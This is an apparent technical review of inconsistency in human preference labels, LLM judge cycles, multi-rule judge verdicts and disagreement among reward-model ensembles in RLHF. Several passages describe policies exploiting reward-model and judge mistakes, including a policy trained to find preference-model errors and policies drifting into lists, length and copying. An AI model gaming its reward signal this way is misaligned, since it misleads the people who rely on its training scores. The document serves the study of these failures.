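Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of those 44 cases as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers given by people who have no real opinion. One person rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people construct on the spot. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive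 the second. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how often people give an identical response the same rating.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, so collecting more labels wouldn't cancel out the contradictions. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers couldn't use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

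The verdicts that remain after filtering are not necessarily better. A rater who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 will look very consistent and have a high average, which could produce part of the correlation. Filtering would then mostly select strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model or policy on the filtered labels, and they describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

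### Cycles in judge models' verdicts

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judge models produce cycles. For each prompt in RewardBench 2, a judge compared every pair among four responses. The judge could also declare a tie, which counts as no preference and can't be part of a cycle. The cycle incidence rate is the share of prompts whose comparisons contain at least one cycle.

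The rates ran from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Another passage in the paper gives a maximum of 6.7%, but that is the rate for Qwen3-32B with one particular prompt, so 8.2% seems to be the right figure. A judge that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle for 62.5% of prompts, because six comparisons without ties have 64 possible outcomes and only 24 of them, one for each way of ordering four responses, are free of cycles. If that judge also declared ties at random in about 8% of comparisons, the rate at which the real judges declared them, the figure would fall to about 53%.

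A judge's mistakes can be consistent with one another, so a low cycle rate is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. With the same prompt that gave it a cycle rate of 6.7%, Qwen3-32B picked the right response in 85.7% of comparisons, so about one verdict in seven was wrong. If those mistakes had been random, around a third of prompts would have had a cycle. Most of the mistakes must therefore have fitted into consistent rankings, where a check for cycles cannot detect them. Some may be stable biases, such as a preference for longer responses. Others may be confusions between two responses of nearly equal quality, since swapping neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking without cycles.

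Developers can also lower the rate of cycles without improving the judge, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would produce none. When Liu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to declare a tie in any case of doubt, cycles fell to 2.3%, but accuracy fell to 76.8%. Across the four prompts they compared in training, the more accurate ones produced more cycles, because they led the judge to declare fewer ties, which left more preferences that could contradict one another.

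The order in which a judge reads two responses can also cause contradictions. A model may favour whichever response comes first, even when instructed to ignore the order. The effect on cycles depends on how the developers arrange the comparisons. If the program always shows A before B, B before C and C before D, a judge that always picks the first response will rank them A, B, C, D, and its cycle rate will be zero. If the program shuffles the order for each comparison, the same judge behaves like the coin-tosser and produces cycles for 62.5% of prompts.

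Developers can detect position bias by asking about each pair in both orders, and can treat the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of comparisons, from six to 12 for four responses and from 28 to 56 for eight. Shuffling the order requires fewer comparisons and stops the policy from learning anything from the bias, since a response's position is then unrelated to its content. But the bias still adds a random error to each verdict, which makes the updates noisier.

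### Removing the comparisons that make a cycle

The simplest way to turn a judge's comparisons into rewards is to use each response's win rate within its group. Liu and colleagues propose Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), which first looks for a ranking of the responses that agrees with as many comparisons as possible, then deletes the comparisons that contradict it. A response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

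Finding the exact best order is very slow for large groups, so TCR uses a fast approximation. It puts any response without losses at the front and any response without wins at the back. When there is neither, it picks the response with the most wins minus losses. This takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight, while the judge takes seconds to make the comparisons.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C each have two wins and a loss, so win rates reward them equally. TCR puts D last and must then delete one of the three comparisons among A, B and C. If it deletes C's win over A, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 0 and −3. After GRPO's normalisation, A has an advantage of 0.93 and C has an advantage of 0, whereas win rates would have given A, B and C 0.5 each. Equal rewards describe the evidence better here, because the cycle is symmetric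 and only a tie-break put A above C. Deleting A's win over B or B's win over C would have removed the cycle just as well.

TCR works better when the judge misranks two responses that are far apart in quality. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it prefers D to A. Every cycle includes D's win over A, so deleting that comparison removes every cycle. The rewards become 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the correct order, whereas win rates would have tied A with B and C with D. But A and B start out equal on wins minus losses, so the fast procedure finds this solution only if its tie-break picks A before B.

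Liu and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 12 responses in which each comparison had the same independent chance of being wrong. On average, 85% of the comparisons that TCR deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. These simulations contain only the kind of error that TCR is meant to remove, and their groups are larger than the groups of four responses used to measure cycles.

The more important test is whether TCR produces better policies. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the probabilities of whole responses rather than those of single tokens. They used Qwen3-32B as the judge and 1,000 user requests as the training set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs. "Single scores" means the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 10. Elo is the rating system used in chess.

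| Policy and reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 6.74 ± 0.11 | 7.95 ± 0.02 |
| GRPO, single scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.39 ± 0.12 | 8.12 ± 0.08 |
| GRPO, win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 8.44 ± 0.04 |
| GRPO, Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 6.79 ± 0.11 | 8.32 ± 0.04 |
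| GRPO, TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 7.54 ± 0.34 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 6.58 ± 0.06 | 5.64 ± 0.08 | 7.65 ± 0.01 |
| GSPO, single scores | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.32 ± 0.13 | 6.43 ± 0.10 | 7.86 ± 0.04 |
| GSPO, win rates | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 8.39 ± 0.04 |
| GSPO, Elo | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.31 ± 0.10 | 6.63 ± 0.22 | 8.19 ± 0.07 |
| GSPO, TCR | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 7.46 ± 0.08 | 6.79 ± 0.08 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

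TCR has the highest average in most columns, but many of the ranges overlap. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, it leads win rates by 1.3 points with GRPO and 0.6 with GSPO, but each method varies by about a point between runs. On MT-Bench, TCR is clearly ahead of win rates on the first turn with both GRPO and GSPO, but the second-turn ranges overlap. On WritingBench, TCR is clearly ahead with GRPO, while win rates are slightly ahead with GSPO. No people judged the responses; GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded WritingBench.

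Two other results in the paper suggest that a difference of about one point on Arena-Hard can be due to chance. Liu and colleagues tested HodgeRank, which chooses scores to fit the comparisons by least squares. When every pair in a group has been compared, each response's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. After normalisation, these scores give the same rewards as win rates, apart from possible differences in how the two methods treat ties. Yet HodgeRank reached 52.5 and win rates 51.6. The paper also reports what appears to be the same GRPO experiment a second time, in a table that compares judge prompts. In that table, win rates score 50.6 instead of 51.6, and TCR scores 51.8 instead of 52.9.

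TCR and win rates also give the same advantages in any group without a cycle, again apart from ties. All of TCR's benefit must therefore come from groups with cycles. At a rate of 7%, these groups would probably make little difference. But the rate during training, which Liu and colleagues don't report, could be much higher, because the responses all come from one policy and are probably closer in quality than those in RewardBench 2. Deleting a random comparison from each cycle gave the same Arena-Hard result as leaving the cycles in.

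They also report that TCR scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.0 for GRPO training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 40 million comparisons. Most of that gap has little to do with cycles, since the same policy model already scored 51.9 with plain win rates from the Qwen3-32B judge.

### Noise, or a real conflict between criteria?

TCR assumes that the responses have a true order and that cycles come mostly from random mistakes. Liu and colleagues accept that this assumption can be wrong. For example, one response may be the most accurate, another the clearest and a third the most imaginative, and a judge could reasonably weigh these qualities differently in each comparison. TCR would then delete a valid preference.

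Having the same judge repeat the comparisons could show whether a cycle comes from random error or from conflicting criteria, since a random cycle should usually disappear and the other kind should return. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that recur across samples, but leave this to future work. Their main evidence is that reversing a random comparison in each cycle gave a slightly worse policy than deleting one (51.0 ± 1.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.6 ± 0.9), but the difference is too small to settle the question.

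Other researchers treat cycles as real and build models that can represent them. A general preference model gives each response a vector $v$ instead of a single score, and computes its preference between two responses as

$$s(y_i, y_j) = v_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad W^{\top} = -W$$

The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$. The probability that $y_i$ wins is the sigmoid of $s$. In the simplest case, each vector is a point on a circle and $s$ is the sine of the angle between the two vectors. If A, B and C are spaced 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%.

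But no point on the circle can represent a response D that loses to all three. D loses only to points within half a turn in one direction, and three evenly spaced points cannot all fit into half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove a version of this for a response that beats every member of a cycle. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for such a response.

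Their remedy, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, adds an ordinary score:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The last term lies between −1 and 1 in the simplest case. If A, B and C score 0 and D scores −3, each of the first three has at least an 88% chance of beating D, and the cycle among them remains.

Huang and colleagues tested the models on artificial preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The two-dimensional general preference model couldn't learn the cycle. HRC learned the whole pattern faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and ended up more accurate. This shows that HRC can represent cycles, but not whether real human preferences contain them.

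On RewardBench 2, HRC's average accuracy with Gemma-2B was 57.6%, compared with 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model and 56.4% for the best general preference model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. These gains can't come from representing cycles correctly, because the test measures whether correct responses score above incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues emphasize the items with several equally good answers, where HRC with Llama reached 74.51% (76 of 102 items) and the Bradley–Terry model 73.53% (75 items).

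If cycles are real, the goal of policy training also has to change. Game-theoretic methods look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, that policy writes A, B and C equally often. Training with a reward model that scores all three equally would leave the policy's starting probabilities unchanged. If those were 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, a rival that always wrote C would win 62% of comparisons against it.

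Win rates computed within a group, on the other hand, can make the policy move around the cycle. In a group with six copies of A, one B and one C, the C beats six responses and loses to one, so training favours C. Once C is common, B does best, and once B is common, A does. TCR doesn't stop this. In the first group, it deletes B's win over C, which raises C's reward further.

Huang and colleagues trained policies by self-play, rewarding the policy for responses that would beat its current ones. In the first rounds, their method gives more weight to the ordinary score than to the cyclic term. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, with GPT models as judges. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the policy trained with this method on HRC won 46.8% of comparisons. Policies trained by standard self-play won 42.1% with the general preference model and 40.9% with the Bradley–Terry model.

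Cycles probably do not account for this. The cyclic term had a weight of $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, which is zero in the first round and only 0.42 in the third, while the ordinary score had weights of 2 and 1.58 in those rounds. The best policy therefore came from a schedule that gave the cyclic term much less weight than the ordinary score. Huang and colleagues interpret the schedule as establishing overall quality before adding finer distinctions. But the schedule also strengthens the reward from the ordinary score, which might have helped by itself.

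A model that can represent more patterns of preference can also get more of them wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a heuristic argument that a policy can exploit pairwise preference models more easily than reward models. A simple count also suggests this. For 100 responses to a prompt, 99 score gaps determine everything a reward model predicts, whereas an unrestricted preference model makes a separate prediction for each of the 4,950 pairs. A general preference model lies in between, because it describes each response with only a few numbers.

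Formenti and colleagues showed that policies can learn to find a preference model's mistakes. They trained two policies together, one writing a response and the other writing a rival that made five preference models disagree. In 9.6% of the resulting comparisons, the models disagreed strongly and their average preference was wrong, up from 4.4% before training. A synthetic judge decided which preference was right by a vote over 11 queries, with the two responses shown in random order. However, the overall share of wrong preferences fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the trained policies found more mistakes of this kind but fewer mistakes in total. The experiment did not include ordinary reward models for comparison, so the claim that preference models are easier to exploit is still untested.

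### One rule or the whole list

Judge models can contradict themselves even when they aren't comparing responses. Some developers write rules for a model's behaviour and have a judge check each response against them. They can give the judge all the rules in one query, or use a separate query for each rule and have a program combine the verdicts. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the ruleset, both methods should give the same answer.

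Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that they often don't. The judge answers yes, unsure or no to the question of whether a conversation breaks a rule, and these answers count as 1, ½ and 0. Write $Y_C(s)$ for its verdict on conversation $s$ when it reads the whole ruleset $C$, and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ for its verdict when it reads only rule $c_i$. The judge is inconsistent if

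$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{i} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The test used six judge models, 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules drawn at random, and on 40–80% with all 57.

When a judge's verdicts contradicted each other, the judge was almost always more lenient when given the full list of rules than when given the rule alone. In one conversation, the AI told a user that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full list. Many of the largest shifts involved rules about style, such as being concise or warm, but every judge was also more lenient about a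 rule against pursuing goals that the model hadn't been given.

When Liao and colleagues made the judges write down a verdict on each rule before giving an overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones. The inconsistency therefore came from different conclusions about the individual rules, not from errors in combining them.

It is less clear which conclusions were right. Suppose a judge that reads one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation in 1% of cases. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 2% of conversations when checking two rules, and in 44% when checking 57. A judge that read the full list perfectly would therefore look more inconsistent with the separate verdicts as the list grew. The comparison shows that the full-list verdicts were more lenient than the separate ones, but some of that leniency may be justified.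 As Liao and colleagues point out, surrounding text legitimately affects how courts read a law, and the Model Spec has no official answers to check against.

Telling the judges to go through the rules one by one made three of the six more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its overall verdict on the full list of rules matched its earlier verdicts on single rules, and its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. This training treats the single-rule verdicts as correct, but the researchers say one could equally well train those to match the overall verdict.

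They also kept the same judge and rewrote the rules. An automated process produced two new versions that stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. With these versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% changed from consistent to inconsistent. Another advantage of explicit priorities is that people can read them and object to them.

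Liao and colleagues used GRPO to train the judge but left training a policy on its verdicts to future work. The choice of method could matter a good deal, because a lenient judge would give full reward to some responses that break a rule, and in experiments with verifiers, policies exploited wrongly accepted answers more than any other error. False alarms from separate verdicts would instead push the policy away from harmless responses. To find out which is worse, researchers could train one policy on each kind of verdict and have people check both for violations.

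## Disagreement between reward models trained on the same data

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can rank responses differently, and a policy will learn the mistakes of whichever one trains it. One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which works for mistakes that only some of the models make but not for those they all make.

### What the comparisons leave open

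A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. Preference data cover only a tiny part of the responses a policy could produce, so they don't determine how a reward model should score the rest. Training the policy then moves it towards responses that the data don't cover.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the response answers the question and whether it is a list. After each comparison, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

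$$(1 - p)\,\big(\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where φ is the vector of features and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the data never pair a list with a response that isn't a list, the two list features always cancel, and the weight on lists stays where it was before training. One reward model might start with a weight of 0.3 and another with −0.3. Held-out comparisons of the same kind can't reveal the difference. But by the log-odds formula, with β at 0.1, the odds of writing a list would differ by a factor of about 400 between the two resulting policies.

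Real reward models also change their features during training, and real data contain some pairs that compare a list with a non-list. The starting point can still matter where the comparisons provide little information.

Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. Both models' scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues cite this as an early sign of the problem. Some of the gap may be ordinary overfitting, since each model had learned from different comparisons. However, both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, which Eisenstein and colleagues say may have made the problem look smaller than it is.

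### Twenty-five reward models for each task

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and which part of a large collection of web text the model learned from. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

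The first task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the second was to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons. The third task was to write news summaries that agree with the source article, and its reward models learned from labels on single examples.

The table shows the 25 models' average accuracy on held-out comparisons, the standard deviation, and how often two models chose the same response out of 16. The responses came from the policy before reinforcement learning.

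| Task and size | Accuracy | Same choice, same pretraining run | Same choice, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

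Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the same response less than half the time, although their accuracies were almost identical. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed 6% of the time. Larger models did not agree more often, and among models from the same pretraining run, agreement fell with size.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence of agreement. Two models that are each right 71% of the time would disagree on 41% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. On pairs of the policy's responses, the actual models agreed much more often than independent mistakes would imply, 78–81% of the time across pretraining runs and 86–90% within a run. Models from different pretraining runs therefore disagreed on about one pair in five before any optimisation. Agreement fell from 80% with two responses to 40% with 16, partly because a larger set is more likely to contain several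 good responses with nearly equal scores.

### How the disagreement reaches the policy

Disagreement about which of two good summaries is better might matter little, so Eisenstein and colleagues used other reward models to score the response that one had chosen. For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, an unselected response scored 0.67 on average. After best-of-64 sampling, the chosen response averaged 2.88 under the model that chose it, 2.63 under models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 under models from other runs.

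When measured with reward models from other pretraining runs, 76% of the apparent improvement remained, the same proportion as for best-of-2. Across both comparison tasks and all three sizes, the proportion was between 74% and 83% at the smallest and largest n, and fell only slightly as n grew.

This is roughly what one would expect if the models' scores were noisy measurements of the same thing. Suppose two models' scores for a random response are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of ρ. The models then rank a random pair the same way with a probability of

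$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

and selection by one model raises the other's score by ρ times as much. The largest Reddit models agreed on 78% of pairs, which implies a ρ of 0.77, very close to the measured 76%. Within the range of best-of-n sampling, the disagreement therefore wastes part of the optimisation but doesn't make the responses worse by the other models' standards.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. Every 2,000 steps of PPO training on Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and compared how different reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a small β, and was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. They conclude that the policy becomes highly tuned to the reward model that trained it.

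The falling correlation is not conclusive by itself, because a policy's responses tend to become more alike during training, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently even if the reward models' errors stay the same size. Better evidence comes from a separate evaluator, a larger and more accurate T5 reward model trained on the same preference data (79.5% accuracy on Reddit comparisons). When the policy was trained with a single reward model of the smallest size, the evaluator's average score rose from −0.97 in the most cautious run (β = 0.5) to −0.40 at β = 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at β = 0.01, a drop that similarity among the summaries can't explain.

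### Combining five scores into one

If reward models make different mistakes, an ensemble should protect the policy from many of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, which came either from five pretraining runs or five fine-tuning runs of one pretrained model. They scored each response by the mean of the models' scores, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses on which the models disagree.

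Except for the mean, these ways of combining scores require the reward models' free constants to be comparable. Suppose model 1 scores two responses 2 and 1, and model 2 scores them −9 and −8 because it prefers the second response and has a low constant for this prompt. The minimum scores are also −9 and −8, so model 2 alone decides the ranking. If each model's scores for the pair add up to zero, as the penalty described earlier encourages, model 1 gives 0.5 and −0.5 and model 2 gives −0.5 and 0.5. Both responses then have a minimum of −0.5, a tie that reflects the disagreement. The mean gives a tie in either case because the constants shift both averages equally.

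The choice of formula made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or nearly the best. The next table gives its results for best-of-64 on Reddit posts. The win rate is the share of posts for which the evaluator scored the selected summary above one from the policy without selection.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning runs | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
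| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from different fine-tuning runs at every model size, but using a larger reward model helped more than either. A single model with 770 million parameters had a higher win rate than an ensemble of five with 220 million each (1.1 billion in total), and one model with 3 billion did as well as five with 770 million. Developers who can train one larger reward model may therefore gain little from training several small ones instead, particularly since the better kind of ensemble requires five pretraining runs.

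The benefit was greater in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. This table shows the evaluator's average score on the assistant task, again for the mean of five models, all of the smallest size.

| β | Single model | Five fine-tuning runs | Five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

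With a strong penalty, the three are nearly the same. As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy gets worse first. The ensemble from different pretraining runs allows more optimisation before its policy also gets worse. With larger reward models, the policy trained with this kind of ensemble did not get worse at any value of β tested.

Since the evaluator had been trained on the same data as the reward models, it might have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation of the largest models with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. They sampled eight PaLM 2 judgments of each pair of responses in each order. Ensembles again did better than single models. On Reddit posts, ensembles from different pretraining runs did better in best-of-64 than ensembles from different fine-tuning runs, while on the assistant task the difference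 was not significant. But PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than those of the T5 evaluator, which had probably overestimated some policies. No human raters judged the responses.

Coste and colleagues (2023) had used synthetic preference labels and were more optimistic about ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and put more emphasis on the failures that remained.

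### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for failures by checking how the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the reference policy's responses and the preference data. They found five such differences, all of which also occurred in policies trained on an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs.

On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training with any one of three of the five reward models, about half of the policy's responses were lists. The same happened with the ensemble of all five, so including the other two models didn't prevent it.

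The training data don't obviously explain the high scores for lists, because raters preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. But a reward model doesn't learn a separate value for each type of response. If it has learned to favour responses that look organised or thorough, it may score lists highly as a result, and other models with the same training data and architecture may easily do the same.

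On Reddit posts, the policy's summaries became about twice as long. The longest sequence of characters they shared with the post also doubled, which indicates more copying. In the preference data for this task, preferred summaries were also longer than rejected ones and copied more, but only slightly, so policy training amplified both differences.

Training for factual consistency instead made the news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source. An ensemble doesn't prevent this, because every reward model in it gives such summaries a high score. That may be why ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

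These measurements record changes in form, and a list or a longer summary can be an improvement. But the policies moved far outside the range of responses that raters had compared, so the data provide no reason to trust the reward scores there. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well in close decisions but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

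### Why agreement cannot establish correctness

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose reward model $j$'s error on a response is the sum of a part $c$ that all J models share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If these parts are independent and each model's own part has the same variance, the variance of the error in the average score is

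$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

The expected disagreement $D$, measured as the variance of the models' scores around their mean, is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J - 1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

This assumes that developers have put the scores on a common scale and removed any constant offsets between the models. The second equation does not include the shared part. The errors that disagreement measures are exactly those that averaging the models' scores can reduce.

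For example, if the part of the error that all the models share and the part specific to each model both have a variance of 1, a single model's error has a variance of 2, and the average error of five models has a variance of 1.2. Adding more models can't reduce this below 1. If the shared part instead has a variance of 4 and each model's own part 0.1, the expected disagreement among five models falls from 0.8 to 0.08, so they appear to agree almost completely. But the variance of their average error is 4.02, more than three times as large as before.

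An error shared by every reward model cannot be found by analysing their scores alone. Each score is the true quality plus the model's error, so adding any function $h$ of the responses to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. For example, if five reward models all score a list one point above a paragraph with the same content, the list may be one point better, or the two may be equally good and all five models wrong by one point. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgements or a program that checks answers.

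Afrin and Shihab also show that the quality lost by choosing the response with the highest average score is, on average, at most

$$2\sqrt{2\,v \log K}$$

where K is the number of responses and $v$ measures the spread of the average error, on the assumption that very large errors are rare. If $v$ equals the variance, going from one model to five in the first example lowers this limit by 23%. Increasing K from 16 to 64 raises it by 22%, which uses up most of the benefit. This is an upper limit, so the actual losses could follow a different pattern.

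If researchers use a single stronger judge in place of true quality, they can't distinguish the judge's own random errors from errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose using two judges with independent errors, which cancel when researchers compare the two sets of results. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble may instead share the ensemble's error and so hide it. This would explain why evaluation with PaLM 2 showed overoptimisation that evaluation with T5 did not.

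### Values inherited from the base model

T5 is old and small by current standards, but newer reward models also disagree. *Risk-Aware Alignment* describes ten reward models trained under identical conditions.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measures the variance among the ten scores for each of the better responses in RewardBench. The median variance is 3.81 on chat items and 5.14 on safety items. The scores run from 1 to 20, so a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among ten models built on the same foundation. Some of this variation could come from the free constant in each model's scores, so both papers also examine the difference in score between the better and the worse response.

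*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published reward models from the January 2025 RewardBench leaderboard. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. The token rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer.

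Much of the difference came from the base model, the language model from which developers build a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice between Gemma and Llama accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed. When one developer used the same preference data to build a reward model from each, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

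A broader test used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

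The same tendencies appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave to these words before any reward training. To see whether preference data would remove them, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. The gap became small only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

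That is consistent with underspecification, because few ordinary comparisons involve one-word answers to such questions, and more data should gradually constrain them. But reward models based on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair of published reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000. However, the developer of that pair had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

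Christian and colleagues argue that these biases carry over to the policy, but they didn't train one. One-word answers are also far from what most users ask for. If the effect extends to longer responses, the KL penalty might not limit it. When the policy and reward model are built from the same base model, the reference policy would already have the same biases, and the penalty would keep the trained policy close to it.

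Using different base models may produce more varied reward models than changing the random seed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cautions that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't always desirable. It compared several open reward models, including three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with a model that scores responses against written criteria. On responses from Gemma and Qwen, the criteria-based model agreed with the others about as closely as they agreed with one another.

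### Judges from different laboratories

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested whether an ensemble of judge models from different families protects the policy. The reward was the average log-probability that four models gave to the word "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. The four were the policy itself (a Qwen model) and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than when the policy was the only judge, but training collapsed late in the run in both cases, and in the same way.

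Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, identified an error that judges shared and that also appeared in the trained policy. They trained policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted it if the estimate met a threshold the researchers had set. At the strictest threshold, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

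Judges from four laboratories tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Before training, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B knew 187 of these capitals, none of which came up in training. After training with the strict judges, it refused to name 89–98% of them, but only 1–6% of the present-day capitals it knew. Strictness explains part of the loss. When the researchers graded against the correct answers but added random rejections, so that the policy said "I don't know" equally often, it refused to name 50% of the former capitals.

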